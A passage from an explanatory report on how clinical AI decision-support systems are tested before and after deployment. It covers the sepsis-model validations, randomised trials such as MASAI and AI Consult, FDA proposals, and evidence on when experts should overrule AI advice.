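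Whether a remedy helps can also depend on the AI's error rate. The people who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations followed 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. They outscored the AI because it was right only 60% of the time. If they responded in the same way to a system that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 87%, eight points worse than the system alone. They would do worse than any system with an accuracy above about 81%. People would probably defer more to a better system, so these figures are not a forecast, but a maker who tests a remedy on an artificially bad system still can't assume that it will help with the real one.

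Test sets also usually contain far more disease than ordinary practice does. In the Nottingham study, 40 of the 60 cases were cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a higher share of cancers may unconsciously change how readily radiologists call an image suspicious. A reader who expects cancer in two images out of three may be more likely to re-examine an image without a mark than a reader who expects it in fewer than one in a hundred.

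## What testing would such a system need before and after it is put to use?

Every kind of test leaves something out, so a maker needs several. For example, a study in which two out of three images show cancer can reveal how radiologists respond to a system's mistakes, but not how many cancers a screening programme will miss in routine use. It makes sense to start with cheap checks on paper and finish with expensive trials involving thousands of patients, so that any problems a reviewer could find on paper are found before the system is used in patient care.

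| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Check the written rules | Gaps, contradictions, outdated advice | Whether the rules suit real patients |
| Score the model on held-out cases | Accuracy on cases like the training cases | Accuracy anywhere else |
| Test the joined system | Faults in the links between data, model, rules and screen | Whether experts will use the advice well |
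| External validation | Accuracy in other places or later periods | Accuracy in places nobody has tested |
| Silent trial | Alarms and errors on today's cases at this site | How experts respond |
| Study of experts using it | Whether decisions improve | Whether patients do better |
| Trial that measures outcomes | Whether patients do better | Rare harms, or the effect of later versions |
| Monitoring in use | Drift, and harms too rare for a trial | What would have happened without the system |

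### Checking the written rules

A program can find gaps and contradictions in a rule set by checking every combination of conditions. Each combination should lead to exactly one recommendation or to a deliberate deferral. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations and twenty give about a million, which a computer can still check easily.

Suppose the antibiotic adviser has one rule that halves the dose of B for patients with failing kidneys and another that raises it by half for patients over 120 kg. Each rule is sensible, but both apply to a patient over 120 kg with failing kidneys. Rules can also leave gaps, often at boundaries. If one rule recommends B when the chance of resistance is under 10% and another recommends C when it is over 10%, a patient at exactly 10% gets no advice.

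Outdated content is harder to find automatically. It helps to record, for every rule, the guideline and edition it came from, a review date and the name of the person responsible. When a new edition appears, the maker can then list the rules that depend on the old one.

A rule set can pass all these checks and still be wrong, because the checks compare the rules with each other and not with patients. The vaccination alert would have passed, since its weakness was missing entries in patients' records. If each condition can also be "unknown", ten conditions have 59,049 combinations, but the rule writers then have to decide what the system should do with a blank. This precaution fails if the record software treats a blank as "no".

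### Held-out cases and the rule of three

Held-out cases are past cases that the maker sets aside for testing before fitting the model. All of a patient's records have to be either held out or used for fitting, or the model may score well because it was fitted to other records of the same patients. The model should also get only the facts that would have been available when the advice was due.

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one possible reason for the model's poor results in later tests. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that uses those orders can appear accurate when it is only repeating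 the doctor's suspicion.

A related problem with language models is that their training text may include the test questions. Innolitics reports that the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper lists this contamination, saturation and unrepresentative cases as weaknesses of public benchmarks.

An average score says little about rare, serious errors such as recommending a drug that could kill the patient. Suppose the adviser makes no such error in *n* test cases. If its true rate of harmful errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

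(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

By the *rule of three*, if a system makes no harmful errors in *n* test cases, we can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful errors is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Testing 300 cases without a harmful error therefore bounds the rate at about 1%, and a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases. A single harmful error among the 3,000 would loosen the bound to about 1 in 630. The maker would then need about 4,700 cases in total, with no further harmful errors, to get back to 1 in 1,000.

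A maker that offers its system in twelve fields needs 36,000 cases to get this assurance in each. If it spreads 3,000 cases across them, each field gets 250, and finding no errors in 250 cases shows only that the error rate is below 1.2%, with the same confidence. Even 36,000 cases make a slightly lenient test, because if the true error rate were 1 in 1,000 in every field, each field would have a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passed would be 46%. Keeping that overall chance to 5% would take about 5,500 cases per field, or 66,000 in total.

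The rule assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will handle, and that someone would recognise a harmful error. Testing on three thousand routine infections gives no evidence of how the system handles complicated ones. Ten rewordings of one patient's history don't count as ten cases.

### Testing the joined system

A system can fail even when each of its parts has passed its own test. Suppose the adviser's language model correctly identifies allergies in 98% of notes, the laboratory link attaches the right result to 99% of patients, and the rules and resistance model give the right advice in 95% of cases where both inputs are correct. If a wrong input always makes the advice wrong and the errors are independent, the whole system is right about 92% of the time, which is lower than any part's score.

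Some faults don't show up when each part is tested separately. For example, a rule might treat a creatinine level above 2 as a sign of failing kidneys, which makes sense in milligrams per decilitre. If a hospital reports creatinine in micromoles per litre, where a normal result is around 80, the system will treat every patient as having failing kidneys, even though the model and the rule both work as designed.

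To catch such faults, the maker can enter invented patients with known right answers into a copy of the hospital's record system and check what appears on the doctor's screen. The maker should also cut the connection to the laboratory and check whether the adviser defers or uses an old result without warning.

Errors can also come from a system's settings. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe a trial in Kenya in which a temporary configuration error gave some clinicians in the control group access to the AI adviser. The error affected 45 patient visits before the team corrected it. Testing the adviser's answers could not have revealed this error, because the fault was in the settings.

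### What happened to the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic had built and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. This was substantially worse than Epic had reported.

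Part of the gap came from the reference standard. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Epic replied that doctors and nurses should use a higher alarm threshold to reduce false positives. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more patients, and it doesn't answer the main finding, because the AUROC already covers every threshold.

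Even a better result from one hospital wouldn't have shown how well the model would work at others. Later tests of the first version of the Epic sepsis model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several conditions.

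Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, whereas hospitals train the second on their own records. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They set the alarm at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

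| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alarm score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version beat the first at every site. The first version's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the alarm score varied so much between hospitals that one couldn't safely copy another's setting. At Michigan, an alarm score of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, and probably far fewer.

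The last row matters because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before the model could give a reliable score. In a patient's first hour, it can do so only if a complete blood count is available. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching only about 42% of all sepsis cases, which a hospital could not learn from the AUROC alone.

The model did better at sites where more sepsis began in the emergency department, which suggests that it detects infections caught outside hospital more easily than those caught inside. All four sites had first trained it on their own records, so the results don't show how well it would work at a hospital that skips this step. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model itself. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 health care organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 still used the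 first.

### Silent trials and net benefit

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from the people making decisions. Because they don't see the advice, it can't change the outcomes used to judge it. The trial shows whether data arrive in time, how many alarms staff would have to handle on each shift, and whether the system's probabilities are calibrated at this site.

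That is a concern with sepsis because the definition in the 2026 study counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alarm that prompts those orders can make the patient more likely to meet the definition, and so make the alarm more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alarms and couldn't turn them off. Only the old version ran silently, after the new one had replaced it. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which is some reassurance. A hospital's best chance to run a silent trial is before it first switches a system on.

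The hospital also has to decide in advance what to do if the hidden output indicates that a patient is in danger. A doctor outside the treating team could review the most urgent alarms, though this would make the trial less silent.

A silent trial produces counts of true and false alarms, and *net benefit* combines them into one number:

net benefit = (true alarms ÷ *n*) − (false alarms ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

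Here *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the lowest risk at which a doctor would want to act. A doctor who thinks a 10% risk of sepsis is worth checking accepts nine false alarms for each true one, so a false alarm counts as one-ninth of a true one. At a threshold of 20%, it counts as a quarter. A system that never raises an alarm has a net benefit of zero.

The following table applies the formula to the published sepsis rates, sensitivities and specificities from the four health systems. All figures are approximate and per 1,000 patients.

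| | True alarms | False alarms | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 24.6 | 163 | 6.5 | −16.2 |
| Oregon | 38.4 | 112 | 25.9 | 10.3 |
| Emory | 21.0 | 58 | 14.6 | 6.5 |
| MetroHealth | 10.8 | 39 | 6.4 | 1.0 |

At Michigan, the alarms are worth having for doctors who accept nine false alarms per true one, but worse than having no alarms for doctors who accept only four. A different alarm score might suit the latter group better. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC of the four but one of the lowest net benefits, mainly because fewer of its patients have sepsis.

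The table counts each patient once, but the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes. If every score above the limit counted as an alarm, and an alarm was correct only when sepsis followed within 12 hours, only 1 in 21 to 1 in 35 alarms would be correct, depending on the site. Net benefit would then be negative at all four sites, at either threshold. The system's usefulness therefore depends partly on whether the hospital silences repeat alarms and what it asks staff to do about each one. Net benefit also counts an alarm in full even if the doctor has already noticed the patient's sepsis.

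### Studying experts as they use the system

The next test is to give the system to some experts and compare their decisions with those of similar experts who lack it. One example is ALLIANCE, a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language-model adviser that received the European Union's CE mark as a medical product in March 2025. The trial appeared in 2026 as a preprint, before peer review. In it, 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three written cases of rheumatic disease, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). Half could use Prof. Valmed. The others could use anything except language models, according to Veeva's *Evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*, a copy of the trial's registry entry.

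| | With Prof. Valmed | With other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before looking anything up | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The before-and-after figures in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) show why a study needs a control group. Without one, the software would have been credited with an improvement of 11 percentage points, even though ordinary searching produced a slightly larger one. The difference in the third row could be due to chance.

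Saving 112 seconds per case is useful, since it adds up to 37 minutes over 20 such cases. But physicians using the software were on average 57% confident in diagnoses that were right 33% of the time, and the researchers saw signs of substantial over-reliance. A doctor who reaches a wrong diagnosis quickly and confidently may order fewer of the tests that would have corrected it.

The trial has about 250 diagnoses, but they cover only three cases, each of a different disease and all from published case reports. The software alone was right 33.3% of the time, which is what it would score if it always got one case right and missed the other two. Three different diseases could have given quite a different result. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists, and none of the physicians examined a patient. The trial is decent evidence that the software saved time on these cases,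 but weak evidence about its accuracy in rheumatology as a whole.

### Trials that measure what happens to patients

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast cancer screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in earlier results, screening with AI reduced reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers.

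Detecting more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and that were diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88.

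ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction in diagnoses in the following years. The trial doesn't establish a reduction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. What it does establish is *non-inferiority*. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the upper limit of 18% falls just inside that margin. For a system that cuts reading work by almost half, doing no worse is a valuable result.

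The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 338 screening cancers and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with 262 and 93 without it. Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. The trial also didn't measure deaths, which would require far more women and many more years.

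A comparable trial has now tested a language model. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built an adviser called AI Consult into its record software. It reads what the clinician types and offers comments without being asked. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Every surveyed clinician with access said it improved their care.

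Agweyu and colleagues then ran the randomised trial in which the configuration error occurred. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma. About half the officers had AI Consult, which used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, now an old model. An expert panel judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

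Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. There is a good reason for the adjustment, even though the reversal looks suspicious. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. The estimated effect was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

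Other measures looked better. Reviewers who read 2,000 sets of notes were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the language model cost. But officers were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for patients with fever, although that comparison was small. An adviser that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the treatment, so a trial that assessed only the notes would have made AI Consult look more useful than it proved to be.

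One reason may be that officers often disregarded good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the adviser's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed 20% fully and 57% partly, and ignored 23%. The experts thought the officer's choice of how far to follow the advice was justified in only 28% of these cases.

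Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm caused by AI Consult among the 4,693 patients in the AI group. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such harm is about 1 in 1,560. The true limit is somewhat higher, because patients who share a clinician aren't independent and reviewers could have missed a link between AI Consult and a patient's harm. Detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital stays would have required more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

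Outcome trials are also slow. MASAI enrolled its last patient in 2022 and reported interval cancers in 2026. By the time such a trial ends, the maker has usually replaced the version being tested.

### Monitoring in use

Monitoring has to cover what the trials couldn't, but counting harmful errors is too slow on its own. If a hospital uses the adviser for 500 patients a month and 1 recommendation in 1,000 is harmful, it will see about one harmful error every two months. If the rate doubles, it will see about one a month, and a year may pass before anyone can tell the increase from bad luck.

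Faster signals include the share of cases with a missing input, the number of alarms per day, the share of cases the system defers, and how often experts override it. Each can change within days of a fault, but a change doesn't show that the advice has become worse, so someone has to investigate. The hospital also needs experts to review a random sample of cases in full, including cases in which the doctor accepted the advice. If reviewers check 100 cases a month and find no harmful error, the upper bound on the harmful error rate for that month is 3%. After 30 such months, the bound for all the cases combined is 1 in 1,000, provided the system hasn't changed in the meantime.

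A monitoring plan also needs limits that trigger an action. For example, the hospital might switch off recommendations for A after a single missed allergy, and return to a silent trial if calibration on the random sample falls outside an agreed range.

There is little published guidance on this stage. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and Russell, 2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing or evaluating such systems and found none that suggested involving practitioners in monitoring after sale, although practitioners see the failures first. Reports from real use are also scarce. *Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Bogner, Thomas and colleagues) screened 10,875 articles and found only 13 that met its criteria for describing how a system was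 put into practice. The search ended in May 2022, so it missed almost everything on language models.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices covers much of this sequence. The FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and proposes no change in how it regulates these devices. Formal policy may be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington's analysis, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

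The paper places each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One is how far the function directs or takes action, ranging from general information through specific advice and supervised action to unsupervised action. The other is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Among the FDA's examples, as Innolitics describes them, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising on an insulin dose ranks high even though the software only gives information. An instruction still counts as an instruction if the software adds "talk to your doctor". The antibiotic adviser would probably sit in the middle of the first axis and near the top of the second.

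Makers would then test the finished device on elements chosen from a list of ten, depending on its use and risk. The right-hand column below shows how the elements apply to the antibiotic adviser.

| Element | A possible test for the antibiotic adviser |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | It flags signs of septic shock, without flagging everyone |
| Staying within scope | It declines to choose a cancer drug, even under pressure |
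| Calibration and deferral | It withholds advice when its guideline is out of date |
| Clinical knowledge | It knows which antibiotics are unsafe in pregnancy |
| Gathering information | It asks about allergies when the record is blank |
| Calculation | It adjusts doses for kidney function and questions a weight of 700 kg |
| Communication | Doctors understand the advice and don't accept it blindly |
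| Robustness | Rewording the notes doesn't change the drug |
| Performance in subgroups | It does equally well for patients of different ages and backgrounds |
| Acting as an agent | It waits for approval before placing an order |

Such tests may not show how a device performs in real care, so the paper adds five forms of clinical confirmation. From least to most rigorous, they are tests on past patients' data, silent trials, consultations with actors playing patients, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and prospective studies, which may be randomised. Not every device would need a prospective study. Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the FDA's existing risk classes.

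The most contentious part is the FDA's question about whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if makers monitored their devices more closely afterwards. Makers might repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watch for drift.

Innolitics strongly favours monitoring after launch over studies before sale. It argues that a study before sale examines one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. It says monitoring covers the patients and versions that matter, and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in this view, but its argument is sound for rare harms. Penda's researchers couldn't reach 100,000 patients in a trial, whereas a widely used product might reach that many in weeks.

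The same arithmetic also supports the case against. A maker that has seen no harmful error in 300 cases can't exclude a rate of 1%. If 100,000 patients receive advice before monitoring finds the problem, up to 1,000 could receive harmful advice. Monitoring also works only if someone establishes the right answer for a fair sample of cases. At five minutes per case, experts would need 250 hours to review 3,000 cases, and a maker has less reason to pay for this work once the product is selling.

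Poor results may also have little effect once a product has been sold. More than 100 organisations were still using the first Epic model four years after the 2021 study. Some may have had good local results, but this suggests that evidence alone doesn't take a product out of use. Relying on testing after sale looks reasonable for functions with limited consequences, or where the maker has agreed in advance which results would force it to stop. It is much harder to justify for a system that could recommend A to a patient who is allergic to it.

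### Independent validation and reporting standards

Banks have long used models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much a portfolio might lose. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risks of relying on such models. It called for "effective challenge", which is critical review by people who understand the model, have no stake in its approval, and have enough authority to get it changed. These reviewers were to examine the model's design, compare its predictions with results, and monitor it for as long as the bank used it. Supervisors revise such guidance, so the 2011 wording may no longer be in force.

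A hospital that buys an adviser often has no equivalent of a bank's validators. Epic's first model was in hundreds of hospitals before the 2021 study appeared, and the researchers complained that its proprietary design made it hard to examine. A hospital could give a small team access to the documentation and test data, and the power to block a release. But a bank's validators usually work for the bank, so their independence is limited, and outsiders who use the same flawed reference standard as the maker will repeat its mistakes.

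Reporting standards help others check a test. TRIPOD+AI lists what researchers should report when they develop or evaluate a prediction model, and Wong and colleagues followed it in 2026. DECIDE-AI covers early, small-scale studies of AI decision support in live care, including how people use it. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials, whose reports should include details such as the software version, how staff handled the system's inputs and outputs, and what errors the system made.

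Reporting guidelines cover what researchers disclose, not how well the system performs, so a study can follow them fully and still report that the system is useless. They may also leave out the people who know the work best. Evans and colleagues found that no reporting guideline in their review required expert clinical input.

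## Should the expert be free to overrule the system?

If a trial shows that a system gives better advice than the experts who use it, a hospital may ask why those experts can still overrule it. Most advisory systems leave the final decision to a person, partly for legal reasons, which the next section covers. This makes decisions more accurate if experts are right more often than the system in the cases where they depart from its advice, even if the system is better overall.

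### When an override helps

Overrides raise accuracy only if the expert is right more often than the system in the overridden cases. Suppose the antibiotic adviser is right in 850 of 1,000 cases and the doctor overrides it in 100. The number of correct decisions rises above 850 only if the doctor is right in more of those 100 cases than the adviser was.

| In the 100 overridden cases | Harmful pattern | Helpful pattern |
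|---|---|---|
| Adviser was right | 60 | 30 |
| Doctor was right | 30 | 60 |
| Neither was right | 10 | 10 |
| Final accuracy | 850 − 60 + 30 = 820 (82%) | 850 − 30 + 60 = 880 (88%) |

The doctor's skill in the other 900 cases doesn't affect the result, because the doctor follows the adviser's recommendation in them. A doctor who, working alone, would be right for only 70% of patients can therefore raise the final accuracy from 85% to 88%, but a doctor who is better than the adviser overall can lower it by overriding correct recommendations.

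The condition is hard to meet when the system is good. The first of the two hypothetical doctors in the section on wrong advice accepted 73% of the right advice in disputed cases and rejected 80% of the wrong advice. That still meant 40 wrong overrides and 40 right ones, which is no better than always following the adviser. If the adviser had been right in 190 of the 200 disputes instead of 150, the same rates would have produced about 51 wrong overrides and 8 right ones. An expert's overrides can start to do more harm than good when the system improves, even if the expert's judgement hasn't changed.

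Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. On the scale used earlier for deferral, an ordinary wrong recommendation counts as 10 units of harm, and giving drug A to a severely allergic patient counts as 1,000. The 60 wrong overrides in the harmful pattern would add 600 units. But if 2 of the 30 right overrides each prevented an allergic reaction, the 30 together would prevent 2,280 units, and patients would be better off even though accuracy fell to 82%.

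### Formulas and clinicians

The case for limiting overrides goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. His 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple formulas, for example of who would do well in training or break parole. The formulas did as well or better in almost all of the studies. Later reviews had similar results, including a review of 136 studies, which Kahneman and Klein cite.

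Those studies mostly compared a clinician alone with a formula alone, which leaves open what happens when the clinician sees the formula's answer and can change it. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones, as in the harmful pattern in the table. Every patient is unusual in some respect, and clinicians can easily mistake an unusual detail for one that matters. Dawes and his colleagues thought that clinicians who overruled the formula less often might beat it, but said that nobody had tested this properly.

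### Experiments that combine people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI. The figures below give differences in performance in standard deviations, where about 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

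| People with AI, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

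In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision. If that person sees the AI's answer in every case, the net effect of the overrides is the final accuracy minus the AI's own accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so their overrides lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points compared with the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so their overrides raised accuracy by 17 points.

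These averages are a weak guide to any particular hospital. The participants included students and paid online workers as well as doctors. The comparison with the better of the two also slightly understates the combination's relative performance, because the higher of two uncertain scores, picked after the experiment, tends to be too high. In the 2026 review, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the review's 1,955 results came from experiments that had also measured the AI alone.

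Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people and AI keep working together, but with each doing the parts of a task it does better instead of both making the whole decision. Only 3 of the experiments in the 2024 review had tried this. The 2026 review found better results where people and AI divided the work, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too. With the antibiotic adviser, the model would estimate resistance, the doctor would ask about allergies, and neither would override the other's part without a reason.

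### Judges who overrule risk scores

Many US courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime. In one trial described in *Man and machine* (2026), judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether they were right to depart from them in the other 30% of decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.

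Judges who beat the algorithm seem to use different information from judges who did worse than it. *Man and machine* reports that the better judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances, while the others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The evidence comes from only 62 judges and is subject to the selective labels problem. Even so, a single rule for all judges would probably either stop a few from using their skill or let many keep making errors.

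Experts can also apply overrides unequally. Kentucky introduced a risk score to reform bail, but judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). Racial gaps in release widened, and the number of releases didn't rise.

The same paper explains that strict use of a risk score in Virginia would have lengthened young people's sentences, and that judges avoided some of this increase by departing from the score. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that judges also relied on the score less over time. They may not have thought it was wrong, since it estimated the risk of reoffending, while a sentence also depends on how much a young person deserves blame. The override condition assumes that the expert's decision and the system's prediction address the same question,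 and a better prediction can't settle the disagreement when they don't.

### The JAMA article and the doctors' reply

In August 2026, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?*, a perspective essay that reports no new experiment (Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). Some headlines presented it as a finding that AI had overtaken doctors, including 凤凰网's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and his son Neal wrote the essay. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and his father has invested in it and in OpenAI.

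The essay relies on other people's studies. Emanuel and Baker-Butler say that they reviewed all comparisons of doctors and AI in medicine published since January 2024. Medical Economics gives these examples from the essay:

| What the study measured | AI | Doctors or usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint, in 159 simulated consultations (Google's AMIE) | 97% | 50% |
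| Correct diagnosis ranked first in complex cases (OpenAI's o3) | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 of those cases |
| Correct diagnosis in 56 difficult cases (Microsoft's diagnostic system) | About four times as often as doctors | No access to colleagues, books or the internet |
| Median time to reach the best insulin dose, in a 2023 trial (a voice-based system) | 15 days | More than 56 days |

The results are impressive, but none of the four shows what happens when a doctor can correct the AI. As evidence that doctors make AI's results worse, the essay cites the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. It also cites research on algorithm aversion, which suggests that highly trained experts are the most likely to reject good advice.

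In a reply that appeared in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler add that doctors at the Los Angeles urgent care clinic discussed earlier scored lower than the AI although they had access to its recommendations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of the doctors may never have read the advice, in which case they didn't override it. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult is better evidence from real care for the essay's argument, because clinicians there often disregarded sound warnings.

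The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, disagrees with the essay. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that several of the studies were simulations instead of blinded trials and that some didn't support the argument. He also pointed to research from February 2026 in which most people failed to get the medical help they needed from a chatbot. Emanuel replied that the essay is a forecast for four years ahead.

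Whyte's first objection is sound, and the essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) also says that these comparisons do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. The chatbot study is more disputed. Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that its participants were describing somebody else's symptoms, and that a real patient with the worst headache of their life would have said so. Their criticism is fair, though real patients also leave out facts they don't realise are important.

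Whyte also makes an argument that doesn't depend on accuracy. The AMA published a framework that keeps doctors central to care in the same week the essay appeared. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that Whyte asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them, and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in medicine, takes a position between the two. He accepts that AI often does better when given a tidy set of facts, and that doctors who intervene can make matters worse, but he thinks the essay undervalues what doctors contribute beyond diagnosing and choosing treatments. A hospital could keep doctors for those reasons and still restrict when they may change a dose.

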